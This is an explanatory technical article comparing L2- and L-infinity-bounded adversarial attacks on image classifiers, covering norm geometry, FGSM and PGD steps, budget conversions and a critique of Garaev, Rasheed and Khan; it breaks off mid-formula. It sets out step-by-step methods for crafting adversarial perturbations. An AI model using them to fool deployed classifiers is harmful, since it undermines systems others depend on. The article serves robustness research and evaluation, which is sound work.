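# L2 and L-infinity adversarial attacks: their effects on network representations and decision boundaries

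## What is being compared when an attack is bounded in L2 or in L-infinity?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier changes an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it but a person still recognises what it shows. According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), two research groups independently found in 2013 that attackers can produce such images effectively by using gradients, which measure how a network's output responds to small changes in its input. Building a classifier that resists these attacks and stays accurate is still an open problem.

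An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, and most work measures the size of that change in one of two ways. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, taken over the whole image. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The two limits allow different sets of altered images, which may affect the change the attacker makes, what the network computes internally, and how close an image seems to lie to a different label.

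Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, argued that L-infinity attacks are more dangerous than L2 attacks and that researchers had underestimated them. Whether this is right depends a good deal on what counts as a fair comparison between the two norms.

### Images, scores and boundaries

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Much of the evidence on the two norms comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane and bird, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers. The dataset stores these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1.

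An image x is then a point in a space of d = 3,072 dimensions. An attack adds a perturbation δ, a second list of 3,072 numbers, to get the altered image x + δ. The entries of x + δ must also lie between 0 and 1 for it to be a valid image.

The classifier turns the image x into one score per class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the standard arrangement, in which the image passes through a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into values between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest value, which is also the class with the highest score because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

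Each layer outputs a list of numbers, called activations, which is the network's representation of the image at that layer. The last layer before the scores is of most interest. In ResNet-18, a common network of moderate size, the representation there has 512 entries. The scores are normally a linear function of this representation, so any attack that changes the label has to move it, but how far is an open question. Comparing the representations of clean and attacked images is an old method that is still in use. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) compares them at the last layer before the scores for 1,000 images of handwritten digits.

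The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) define the boundary between classes i and j slightly more broadly, as every input where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x), with fᵢ the score of class i. Their definition includes ties between lower-ranked classes, which don't affect the label. The decision boundary divides the space of images into regions, each with one label, and Paiton and colleagues point out that these boundaries describe a classifier completely.

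Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, measure robustness at an image by its boundary distance, the norm of the smallest perturbation that changes its predicted label. They worked mainly in L2, but the definition accepts any norm. The distance depends on the norm chosen, and the perturbation that is smallest in L2 need not be smallest in L-infinity.

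The boundary distance is measured in the space of images, which has 3,072 dimensions, whereas a displacement of the representation is measured in the space of activations. A long move in one space does not by itself imply anything about lengths in the other.

### What the attacker may do, and how a defender trains

Most experiments on the two norms assume a white-box attacker, who knows the whole network, including its weights. Few real attackers know this much, but according to NIST, researchers study white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. Most of the attacks are also untargeted, so they succeed if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular one.

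Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the network gives less weight to the correct label y. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ is the chosen norm and ε is the budget. In some attacks, the attacker instead looks for the smallest δ that changes the label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) states that the norm and the radius ε are both part of the specification. A claim that a network withstands attacks of size 0.1 has no meaning unless the norm is given.

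Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training procedure. Ordinary training picks the weights θ that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training picks the weights that solve

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the network classifies even the attacked images correctly. The inner step is only approximate, since nobody can solve it exactly for a deep network. The method usually lowers accuracy on clean images somewhat, and it is slow because every round of training needs new attacks. The training attacks must also be bounded in a chosen norm, which produces either an L2-trained or an L-infinity-trained model, and a tester can then attack either model in either norm.

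Results are usually reported as robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Zhao defines the ideal quantity, robust risk, as the probability that some perturbation within the budget produces a wrong label. A real attack can miss such a perturbation, so, sampling error aside, measured robust accuracy can be higher than one minus the robust risk but not lower.

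### The two norms

For a perturbation δ with entries δ₁, …, δ_d, the definitions are

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|.

Suppose an attacker changes each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.01, some up and some down. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half steps on the original scale of 0 to 255. The L-infinity norm of this perturbation is 0.01, and its L2 norm is √(3,072 × 0.01²), or about 0.55.

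Now suppose the attacker changes only the red value of one pixel, by 0.5. The L-infinity norm of this change is 0.5, and so is the L2 norm, because the sum of squares has only one nonzero term.

Which of the two perturbations is smaller depends on the norm. The evenly spread one is slightly larger in Euclidean (L2) length, but the concentrated one is fifty times larger when measured by its largest single change (L-infinity). An L-infinity budget of 0.03 therefore allows only the evenly spread perturbation, while an L2 budget of 0.52 allows only the concentrated one.

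The norms cannot disagree without limit, however. For every perturbation,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d × ‖δ‖∞.

The left half holds because the sum of squares includes the square of the largest entry and the other terms cannot be negative. The right half holds because each of the d terms is at most ‖δ‖∞², so the sum is at most d × ‖δ‖∞². Taking square roots gives both results. The two examples are cases of equality. The left half is an equality when the perturbation has a single nonzero entry, and the right half is an equality when all entries have the same magnitude.

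For CIFAR-10, √d = √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so the L2 norm of a perturbation can be anything from 1 to 55.4 times its L-infinity norm, depending on how evenly the perturbation spreads over the image. A factor of 55 is large enough for the choice of norm to matter, even though mathematicians call two norms equivalent when fixed factors like these bound their ratio.

The factor also grows with image size. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for larger networks, it is about 388. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses the inequality at that size to make two attacks roughly comparable. An L-infinity budget of 3/255 allows an L2 norm of at most about 4.6, and the paper pairs it with an L2 budget of 5.

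*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a method that detects attacked images using a bound on how much a network's output can change per unit of change in the input. The same factor makes this bound much looser in L-infinity than in L2, because a change of one unit in L-infinity can measure many units in L2. The detector therefore raises far more false alarms in L-infinity.

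### A cube and a ball

A budget defines a region around the image. The perturbations with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε fill a ball of radius ε. Those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε fill a cube with sides of length 2ε, because each entry can range from −ε to ε independently of the others. If an image consisted of only two numbers, the regions would be a disc and a square.

If both budgets have the same ε, the ball lies inside the cube and touches each face at its centre. The cube's corners are only 1.41ε from the cube's centre in two dimensions, but 55.4ε away in 3,072 dimensions. Even a point picked at random from the 3,072-dimensional cube lies about 32ε from the centre. Drawings of a disc in a square are misleading because nearly all of the high-dimensional cube is outside the ball.

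One could instead enlarge the ball until it reaches the cube's corners, which takes a radius of ε√d. The cube then lies inside the ball, and Fawzi and colleagues observe that its share of the ball's volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. Neither choice is neutral, because the smaller ball gives the L-infinity attacker far more room and the larger one gives the L2 attacker far more.

Both regions approximate the set of altered images that a person would still label the same way, which is harder to define. Carlini and Wagner write that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. Fawzi and colleagues give examples for and against L-infinity. Images of handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, and changing every pixel by 0.1 does not turn a 3 into a 7, so an L-infinity limit keeps the true class fixed. But they also construct pictures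 of a basketball and a soccer ball that differ by less than 0.11 at every pixel. An L-infinity budget of 0.11 therefore lets the attacker replace one picture with the other, and a classifier that changes its label is correct. An L2 region with the same volume as the L-infinity region excludes this swap. They conclude that the right norm depends on the application, which seems the most one can say in general.

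### The claims of Garaev, Rasheed and Khan

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that attacks work by exploiting "non-robust" features, patterns in a data set that help to predict the label but mean nothing to a person. If so, a network trained on images without those patterns should resist attack. Garaev and colleagues trained such networks and found that they generally did not resist L-infinity attacks. To see whether the choice of norm could explain this, they compared ordinarily trained, L2-trained and L-infinity-trained models, mostly on CIFAR-10. Garaev, Rasheed and Khan published an expanded journal version, *Not So Robust after All*, in 2024.

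They drew three conclusions about the norms. L-infinity attacks disturb a network's representations more than L2 attacks do, even when a person can see neither perturbation. L-infinity adversarial training brings the decision boundary closer to the images, although one would expect training against attacks to push it away. And a developer who tests a model only with L2 attacks may get "a false sense of security". In the journal version, they attribute the smaller distance to the boundary to L-infinity attacks in the introduction but to L-infinity training in the conclusion. The experiment compares models that differ in how they were trained, so it can support only the claim about training.

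Garaev and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had looked so closely at the differences between the norms before. This slightly overstates the novelty of their work, since Fawzi and colleagues had discussed those differences nine years earlier, though they focused on geometry and did not measure what each attack does inside a network.

A more serious difficulty is that Garaev and colleagues ran each kind of attack at the budget customary for its norm, and those budgets allow perturbations of very different Euclidean length. If the L-infinity attack moves the representation further, the cause might be the cube shape of the L-infinity ball or only the perturbation's greater length. They partly acknowledge this when they suggest that the customary budgets may be too loose, which could explain why the L-infinity attacks had the larger effect. Distinguishing the two explanations requires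 a comparison in which only the norm that limits the attacker differs, with the perturbations matched in L2 norm or the attacks matched in success rate.

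## How does the norm shape the perturbation an attack produces?

Most attacks begin with the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written g. It has one entry for each number in the image, and the entry gᵢ is the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by approximately

g · δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

A first-order approximation treats the loss as having a constant slope near the image. Under this approximation, the attacker's problem has an exact solution in either norm.

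### The best step in each norm

An L-infinity budget limits each entry of δ separately, so the attacker can maximise the terms of this sum one by one. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε. The best perturbation is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), where sign(g) has a 1 for every positive entry of g and a −1 for every negative one. It raises the loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of g.

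Under an L2 budget, a larger change to one entry leaves less of the budget for the others. The gain g · δ equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and δ. It is largest when δ points in the same direction as g and uses the whole budget, so the best perturbation is δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which gives a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

The L2 step keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's entries, and the L-infinity step discards them. If the loss is a hundredth as sensitive to one pixel as to another, the L2 step changes that pixel a hundredth as much, while the L-infinity step changes both by ε.

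In both cases the gain is the budget multiplied by the dual norm of g, which is the largest value that g · δ can take when δ has norm at most 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1. More generally, Hölder's inequality implies that if the budget limits the Lp norm, the gain is ε times the Lq norm of g, where 1/p + 1/q = 1 (Zhao). An L1 budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, is the opposite extreme from L-infinity. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) show in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that the best L1 step changes only the entry where the gradient is largest.

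L-infinity attacks gain more than L2 attacks from larger images only if the L2 budget stays fixed. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) points out that the gain from an L-infinity attack depends on the gradient's dual norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. With the usual random starting weights, each of the d entries has a size of about 1/√d, so the sum is about √d and the gain grows with the size of the image. But a fixed L2 budget becomes harder to see as the image grows, because the same length is spread over more pixels. If the L2 budget grows like √d to compensate, the gain depends on d in the same way in both norms.

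### A worked example

An image of four numbers might have gradient g = (0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which has an L1 norm of 1.8 and an L2 norm of 1.

| Attack | Perturbation | Largest change | Applied length | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| L2, ε = 0.1 | (0.08, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02) | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| L2, ε = 0.2 | (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

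With ε = 0.1 in both norms, the L-infinity attack gains almost twice as much as the L2 attack, but its perturbation is also twice as long. An L2 attack of the same length, 0.2, gains 0.20, slightly more than the L-infinity attack. The L-infinity limit of 0.1 rules out that L2 perturbation because its first entry is too large.

### Gain per unit of length

The same holds for any gradient. The L-infinity step ends at a corner of the cube, so its length is ε√d, and its gain is ε‖g‖₁. Its gain per unit of applied length is therefore ‖g‖₁/√d, whereas the gradient direction gains ‖g‖₂ per unit. Dividing the first by the second gives

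‖g‖₁ / (√d × ‖g‖₂),

which is the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g). A cosine cannot exceed 1, so to first order the sign direction never beats the gradient direction at equal length. They tie only if all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. In the example above, the cosine is 0.9.

*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2021) derives the cosine of the angle between a gradient and its sign vector, and shows that it lies between 1/√d and 1, where d is the number of entries in the gradient. The cosine is near the lower bound when one entry is far larger than all the others. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the gradient (0.5, 0.1) makes an angle of 33.7 degrees with its sign vector, so the cosine is 0.83.

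For a gradient g with many entries, we can estimate a typical value of the ratio ‖g‖₁/(√d‖g‖₂) by assuming that the entries are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The average absolute value of such a draw is σ√(2/π), so ‖g‖₁ is close to dσ√(2/π), while ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d. The ratio is therefore close to √(2/π), or about 0.80. This means the sign direction achieves about 80% of the gain that the gradient direction achieves at the same L2 length, so the L-infinity attacker needs a perturbation about 25% longer for the same effect on the loss.

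The 80% figure depends on the Gaussian assumption and is probably too high for photographs in which the network is more sensitive to some regions than others. For example, if a quarter of the pixels show the object, and the gradient's entries there have three times the standard deviation of those in the background, the figure falls to about 69%.

*signSGD* (2018) defines the density of a vector as the square of this cosine and tracks it through a training run on CIFAR-10. Those gradients are taken with respect to the network's weights, so the measured densities don't carry over to images. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) shows that sign steps make faster progress than gradient steps when the gradients are dense and the curvature of the loss meets certain conditions. This is a caution for the first-order comparison, which ignores curvature. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted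 Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, also warn that for larger budgets the higher-order terms can change both the best direction and the size of the effect.

So the formulas give no reason to expect L-infinity attacks to raise the loss more than L2 attacks of the same applied length. If they do in practice, the cause must be something the constant-slope approximation leaves out.

### From one step to many

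The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies the L-infinity solution once. The attacker computes g at the clean image, takes the sign of each entry, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image. The attacker then clips any value outside the valid range of 0 to 1 to the nearest endpoint. The L2 counterpart, which *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (2025) lists as the fast gradient method, adds ε · g/‖g‖₂ instead.

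A single step relies on the slope at the clean image staying the same over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the slope each time.

1. Start from δ = 0, or from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient g at the current image x + δ.
3. Add a step of size α to δ. For L-infinity this is α · sign(g), and for L2 it is α · g/‖g‖₂.
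4. If δ now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation in Euclidean distance. For L-infinity, cut every entry back to the range from −ε to ε. For L2, multiply the whole of δ by ε/‖δ‖₂.
5. Cut the values of x + δ back to the valid range and return to step 2.

The projection shapes the perturbation too. For example, if δ = (0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04) and the budget is 0.1, the L2 projection halves every entry, which preserves the direction. The L-infinity projection reduces only the largest entry, giving (0.1, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04), so the others can still grow in later steps. Repeated steps therefore tend to push the perturbation towards a corner of the cube.

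Maini and colleagues used typical settings when they trained on CIFAR-10. Their L-infinity attack took 40 steps of 0.003 within a budget of 0.03, and their L2 attack took 50 steps of 0.05 within a budget of 0.5. The steps add up to four times the budget for L-infinity and five times for L2, so an attack can reach the edge of the allowed region early and then search along it. For testing, they increased the steps to 100 for L-infinity and 500 for L2, and ran each attack from ten random starting points, which lowers the chance of missing a harmful perturbation.

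PGD perturbations can be shorter than the budget allows. If the gradient at a pixel changes sign during the attack, the perturbation there shrinks and may end up well inside the limit. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, stopped each attack as soon as the label changed, which can also leave much of the budget unused. Experimenters therefore have to measure the applied length rather than infer it from the budget.

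### Why dividing by the largest entry is a weak L-infinity attack

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* uses another method for its "L-infinity" step. It divides g by its largest absolute entry and multiplies by ε. The perturbation stays inside the cube because its largest entry in size is exactly ε.

The rescaled gradient is still not the strongest step, because nearly all its other entries remain below ε and the attacker could raise them to ε without exceeding the L-infinity budget. In the four-number example, the rescaled gradient is (0.1, 0.05, 0.05, 0.025) and its gain is 0.125, compared with 0.18 for the sign step. In general, its gain is ε‖g‖₂²/‖g‖∞, which can't exceed the sign step's gain of ε‖g‖₁ because each gᵢ² is at most ‖g‖∞ × |gᵢ|.

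The perturbation points along the gradient, so it is an L2 step whose length depends on the gradient's largest entry. For real images, it falls well short of the sign step. If the gradient has 3,072 Gaussian entries, the largest is typically about 3.7 standard deviations, so this step is a little over a quarter as long as the sign step and achieves about a third of its gain. An experiment that treats this step as the L-infinity attack will understate what the L-infinity budget allows.

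The sign step is the best single step when the slope is constant, but it may not be the best in an attack with many steps. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that the sign function uses the full budget but permits few directions, only eight in two dimensions. Cheng and colleagues tested an alternative on 1,000 ImageNet-type images (larger photographs in a thousand classes). They kept an L-infinity budget of 16/255 but replaced each sign step with a rescaled gradient, then cut back any entry that exceeded the budget. The smallest scale they considered amounts to dividing the gradient by its largest entry. Intermediate scales worked best.

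The experiments mainly measured transfer, meaning how often images built to fool one network also fool another. From one Inception network to the next version, the ordinary iterated sign attack transferred 29.4% of the time. Gradient steps of the same L2 length as the sign steps transferred 41.9% of the time, and gradient steps with a tuned scale 48.7%. All three attacks fooled the original network on every image, so we can't tell from these results which is stronger when the attacker knows the network. If the slope were constant, the new method could not do better than the sign attack, because ten sign steps of ε/10 would already reach the best corner of the cube. Its advantage must come from curvature or from differences between the networks.

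### What the perturbations look like

In an appendix, Shamir and colleagues compare pictures of perturbations in the two norms. The L-infinity perturbations look like random noise across the whole image, both in Goodfellow and colleagues' panda example and in a PGD attack that Shamir and colleagues ran on an ImageNet photograph. In a 2013 L2 example by Szegedy and colleagues, the perturbation follows the outline of the object and spreads around it in a halo. An L2 PGD attack by Shamir and colleagues produces a similar pattern.

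One explanation for the difference between L2 and L-infinity perturbations is the way each attack normalises the gradient. The pixels that matter most to the classification lie mostly on the object, especially near its edges, so the gradient is larger there. The L2 step preserves this pattern. The L-infinity step raises the tiny entries in the background to the same size as the large entries on the object, so the object's outline disappears from the perturbation.

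A few images are weak evidence, and Shamir and colleagues did not match the lengths of the perturbations. But for a single step, the explanation is little more than arithmetic if the gradient is larger on the object. McNeal and Ratan Murty, who ran both kinds of attack on models that predict brain responses to photographs, also describe L2 noise as appearing to concentrate on the salient parts of an image and L-infinity noise as spread out.

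The norm doesn't fully explain why perturbations look like noise, since L2 perturbations of ordinary networks don't resemble the wrong class either. Shamir and colleagues attribute this to the network's gradient. They argue that natural images lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images, and that the gradient points away from that surface. To test this, they confined L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 to a 128-dimensional approximation of the surface. The perturbations then became meaningful to a person, for example by shortening a plane's wings to make it look like a bird, but their L2 norm had to be about six times as large.

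*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) provides the most direct recent test of how the norm affects a perturbation's distribution over the image. It adds a cap on the change to each entry, in effect an L-infinity limit, to attacks bounded in L1. It then compares each successful capped perturbation with an uncapped one of about the same L1 norm on the same image. For one attack on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, the cap reduced the median largest change from 0.306 to 0.063 and raised the median effective support, a measure of how many entries the perturbation occupies, from 37 to 90. On ImageNet, the median effective support rose from 502 to 981. A difference in total size can't explain this spreading, because the L1 norms were matched. However, L2 attacks are less concentrated than the L1 attacks tested here, so a cap would probably change them less.

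Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, varied the norm from p = 1 to p = 2 on nine network architectures and four image datasets. To compare equally successful attacks, they set each budget so that accuracy fell to a third of its clean value. As p rose, the perturbations generally became less sparse (less concentrated in a few pixels), and sparsity fell fastest between p = 1.4 and p = 1.8. The perturbations also became smoother, but only up to about p = 1.4.

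Duhme and colleagues did not test L-infinity attacks, but one of their two sparsity measures, the Hoyer measure, allows a partial extrapolation. It depends only on the ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm, and it is zero when all entries have the same magnitude. The entries of an FGSM perturbation all have magnitude ε, except where the gradient is zero or clipping to the valid pixel range changes them, so the perturbation is as far from sparse as possible. This does not determine its smoothness, because a perturbation made up entirely of +ε and −ε could be a few large flat patches or a fine checkerboard.

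Smoothness is closely related to spatial frequency, where low frequencies are gradual changes across the image and high frequencies are fine detail. A perturbation's frequency content seems to depend a good deal on the network and the method of attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) finds that L-infinity PGD perturbations have less high-frequency content for an ordinarily trained ImageNet model than for its CIFAR-10 counterpart. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) finds that attacks which adjust pixels directly spread their energy to higher frequencies than an attack which adjusts the compressed code of an image generator.

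L-infinity attacks also don't seem to need any particular band of frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricts L-infinity PGD to either low or high frequencies and applies it to models that answer questions about images. On 400 samples with a budget of 8/255, the two versions differed by about three percentage points on one measure of success and by less than one on the other. These experiments vary the network, the frequency band or how the attacker builds the perturbation, so they can't isolate the effect of the norm on frequency.

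Frequency-based attacks usually describe the image with an orthogonal transform, which amounts to rotating the coordinate axes. A rotation preserves Euclidean length, so an L2 budget allows the same perturbations whether it applies to pixels or to frequency coefficients. A rotation can change the largest entry, so an L-infinity budget allows different perturbations in the two cases. *Frame the adversary* (2026) notes that standard norm limits can fail to match the geometry of the transform that an attack uses. For an orthogonal transform, this problem affects L-infinity but not L2. For example, a single pure frequency of moderate strength can satisfy an L-infinity limit on pixels but exceed the same numerical limit on frequency coefficients, because all of its length falls on one or two of them.

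## When are an L2 budget and an L-infinity budget the same size?

Researchers usually run attacks at a customary budget for each norm. On CIFAR-10, these budgets are usually 8/255 (about 0.031) for L-infinity attacks and 0.5 for L2 attacks. The two numbers are in different units, so comparing them requires a conversion.

The longest perturbation within an L-infinity budget ε changes each of the image's d numbers by ε, so its L2 norm is ε√d. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, this is 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74, about three and a half times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker with that L2 budget can change only 254 of the numbers by 8/255, while the L-infinity attacker can change all of them by that much.

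The table gives the same conversion for other pairs of budgets.

| Images and use | L-infinity budget | Longest perturbation it allows | L2 budget used beside it | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, customary | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy tests of Garaev and colleagues | 0.025 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| CIFAR-10, norm measurements of Garaev and colleagues | 0.03 | 1.66 | 0.25 | 6.7 |
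| ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, customary | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The mismatch between the two budgets is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, even though √d is seven times as large, because the usual budgets for ImageNet are different. If L-infinity attacks outperformed L2 attacks by more on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, the budgets alone could explain it.

Using the same number in both norms makes the mismatch worse, because the L2 ball then lies inside the L-infinity cube. An L-infinity attacker can make any change allowed by the L2 budget, and others too. Garaev and colleagues tested ε = 0.25 in both norms. Their L2-trained ResNet-50 classified 87% of images correctly under a one-step L2 attack and 13% under FGSM. But the L-infinity budget lets the attacker change every input value by a quarter of its full range, which allows an L2 length of up to 13.9, compared with 0.25 for the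 L2 attack.

With the usual budgets, neither the L2 ball nor the L-infinity cube contains the other. The L2 budget would have to be at most 0.031 for the ball to fit inside the cube, and at least 1.74 for the cube to fit inside the ball.

### The norm ratios of successful attacks

The conversion gives only the longest possible perturbation, but Garaev and colleagues also measured actual ones. They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with L2 PGD at a budget of 0.25 and with L-infinity PGD at 0.03. They kept the perturbations that caused a misclassification and divided each one's L2 norm by its L-infinity norm. For each of three ResNet-50 networks, they reported the smallest and largest ratio and the share of images misclassified. They repeated the measurement with FGSM at 0.03.

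| Network | L2 PGD: ratio | L2 PGD: misclassified | L-infinity PGD: ratio | L-infinity PGD: misclassified | FGSM: ratio | FGSM: misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6 to 14.4 | 86% | 43.6 to 55.4 | 96% | 41.9 to 55.4 | 36% |
| L2-trained | 3.3 to 14.3 | 8% | 45.8 to 55.4 | 52% | 40 to 55.4 | 22% |
| L-infinity-trained | 1.6 to 7.3 | 10% | 45.4 to 55.4 | 44% | 45.6 to 55.4 | 13% |

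The ratio describes a perturbation's shape, not its size, because doubling every entry leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the ratio by the largest change, which is normally 0.03 for the L-infinity attacks, gives the L2 length. On the ordinary network, the successful L-infinity perturbations therefore had L2 lengths between 1.31 and 1.66, or five to seven times the L2 budget.

For the L2 attacks, dividing the budget of 0.25 by the ratio gives the largest change to any single input value. On the ordinary network, this change ranges from 0.017 to 0.054, so some of the L2 perturbations would also have satisfied the L-infinity limit of 0.03. On the L-infinity-trained network, it ranges from 0.034 to 0.16, so every successful L2 perturbation that used its full budget exceeded that limit. This would be expected if the training had removed most of the short harmful perturbations inside the cube.

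The ratios also show how concentrated the L2 perturbations are. For 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers, the ratio would be about 15, so the most even of the successful L2 perturbations were about as spread out as random noise, and the rest were more concentrated. But a single unusual image can set the smallest or largest ratio, so averages would have been more informative.

The L-infinity attack caused more errors on all three networks, and far more on the two adversarially trained ones. But its perturbations were at least five times as long, so we can't tell from these error rates how much of the difference is due to the norm. The same pattern appeared on CINIC-10, a larger dataset with images of the same size. There the L-infinity attack fooled the L2-trained network on 52% of images, compared with 12% for the L2 attack.

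A fair comparison of norms needs attacks of similar quality as well as perturbations of similar length, because how well an attack searches can matter more than how large a perturbation it is allowed. FGSM and L-infinity PGD made perturbations of about the same length, but FGSM fooled the ordinary network on only 36% of images, while L-infinity PGD fooled it on 96%. L2 PGD fooled it on 86% with perturbations about a fifth as long as FGSM's.

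Garaev and colleagues suggest that the usual budgets may be too loose, which could weaken their main conclusion that L-infinity attacks are superior. If the budgets explain that superiority, it may not be a property of the norm. The researchers leave a closer analysis to later research.

### Matching the applied length

The most direct remedy is to give both attacks the same Euclidean length. It is better to measure this length for each image and each network than to set the L2 budget to ε√d, because real L-infinity attacks don't quite reach the corners of the cube. Araujo (2021), in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices*, reports the average length of L-infinity PGD perturbations on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. It was 1.40 on an ordinary network and 1.64 on an L2-trained one. At that budget ε√d is 1.72, which would make the L2 budget 23% too large in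 the first case and 5% too large in the second.

The study of capped L1 attacks mentioned earlier, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), is a good model for comparing budgets. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat could not simply give the capped and uncapped attacks the same budget, because an attack may leave much of its budget unused and the cap may change how much.

1. Run the capped attack on an image and keep the perturbation if it succeeds.
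2. Record the L1 norm that this perturbation actually has.
3. Run the uncapped attack on the same image, with that norm as its budget.
4. Check that the two norms agree to within 0.25%, and compare the two perturbations image by image.

They did this for 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from ImageNet. For one of the attacks, the uncapped version also succeeded on 99% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97% of the ImageNet images on which the capped version had succeeded. Shirian and colleagues point out that these percentages are not ordinary success rates, because the procedure starts from images on which the capped attack has already succeeded.

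The design carries over to L2 and L-infinity with little change. An experimenter would run L-infinity PGD at 8/255, record the L2 norm of the perturbation, say 1.5, and run L2 PGD on the same image with a budget of 1.5. Any remaining difference in the effect on the network could not be due to L2 length. Running the procedure in the other direction as well, starting from successful L2 attacks at 0.5, would keep the choice of images from favouring either attack. The matching L-infinity budget would then be around 0.009, or 2.3/255, and usually a little more because the L-infinity perturbation doesn't change every pixel value by the full budget.

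Running an attack under one limit and then altering the finished perturbation to fit the other can be much less effective than applying the second limit during the search. Shirian and colleagues tested a version of this by clipping the largest entries of finished L1 perturbations. On CIFAR-10, clipped perturbations from one attack succeeded on 47% of images, compared with 92% when the attack respected the cap throughout its search. For another attack, the figures were 4% and 92%. An attack that applies the cap during its search can compensate by changing other entries, whereas clipping afterwards only shrinks the largest ones.

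They also found a case in which a tighter limit appeared to make an attack stronger. On a transformer network for ImageNet, one attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so an ideal attacker could not do better with the cap. The search must therefore have worked better under the cap. In a related test on a ResNet-50, raising the number of runs from one to five reduced the capped attack's advantage from four percentage points to two. A small difference between matched L2 and L-infinity attacks could also come from how well each search worked.

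Two attacks of equal L2 length can still differ in their largest single change, their visibility and their success rate. Matching length also somewhat favours the L2 attack, because the gradient direction raises the loss most per unit of length when the slope is constant. It is therefore a demanding test of the claim that L-infinity attacks do more harm. If they still disturbed a network more at equal length, the budgets could not be the explanation. If they disturbed it less, the result would be less informative, because an L2 limit is by definition a limit on length. Matching the largest change instead would favour the L-infinity attack.

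### Matching the volume

Fawzi and colleagues proposed giving the two attackers sets of equal volume. The cube has volume (2ε)^d, and a ball of radius r has volume π^(d/2) r^d / Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. Setting the two equal gives

r = (2ε/√π) × Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d),

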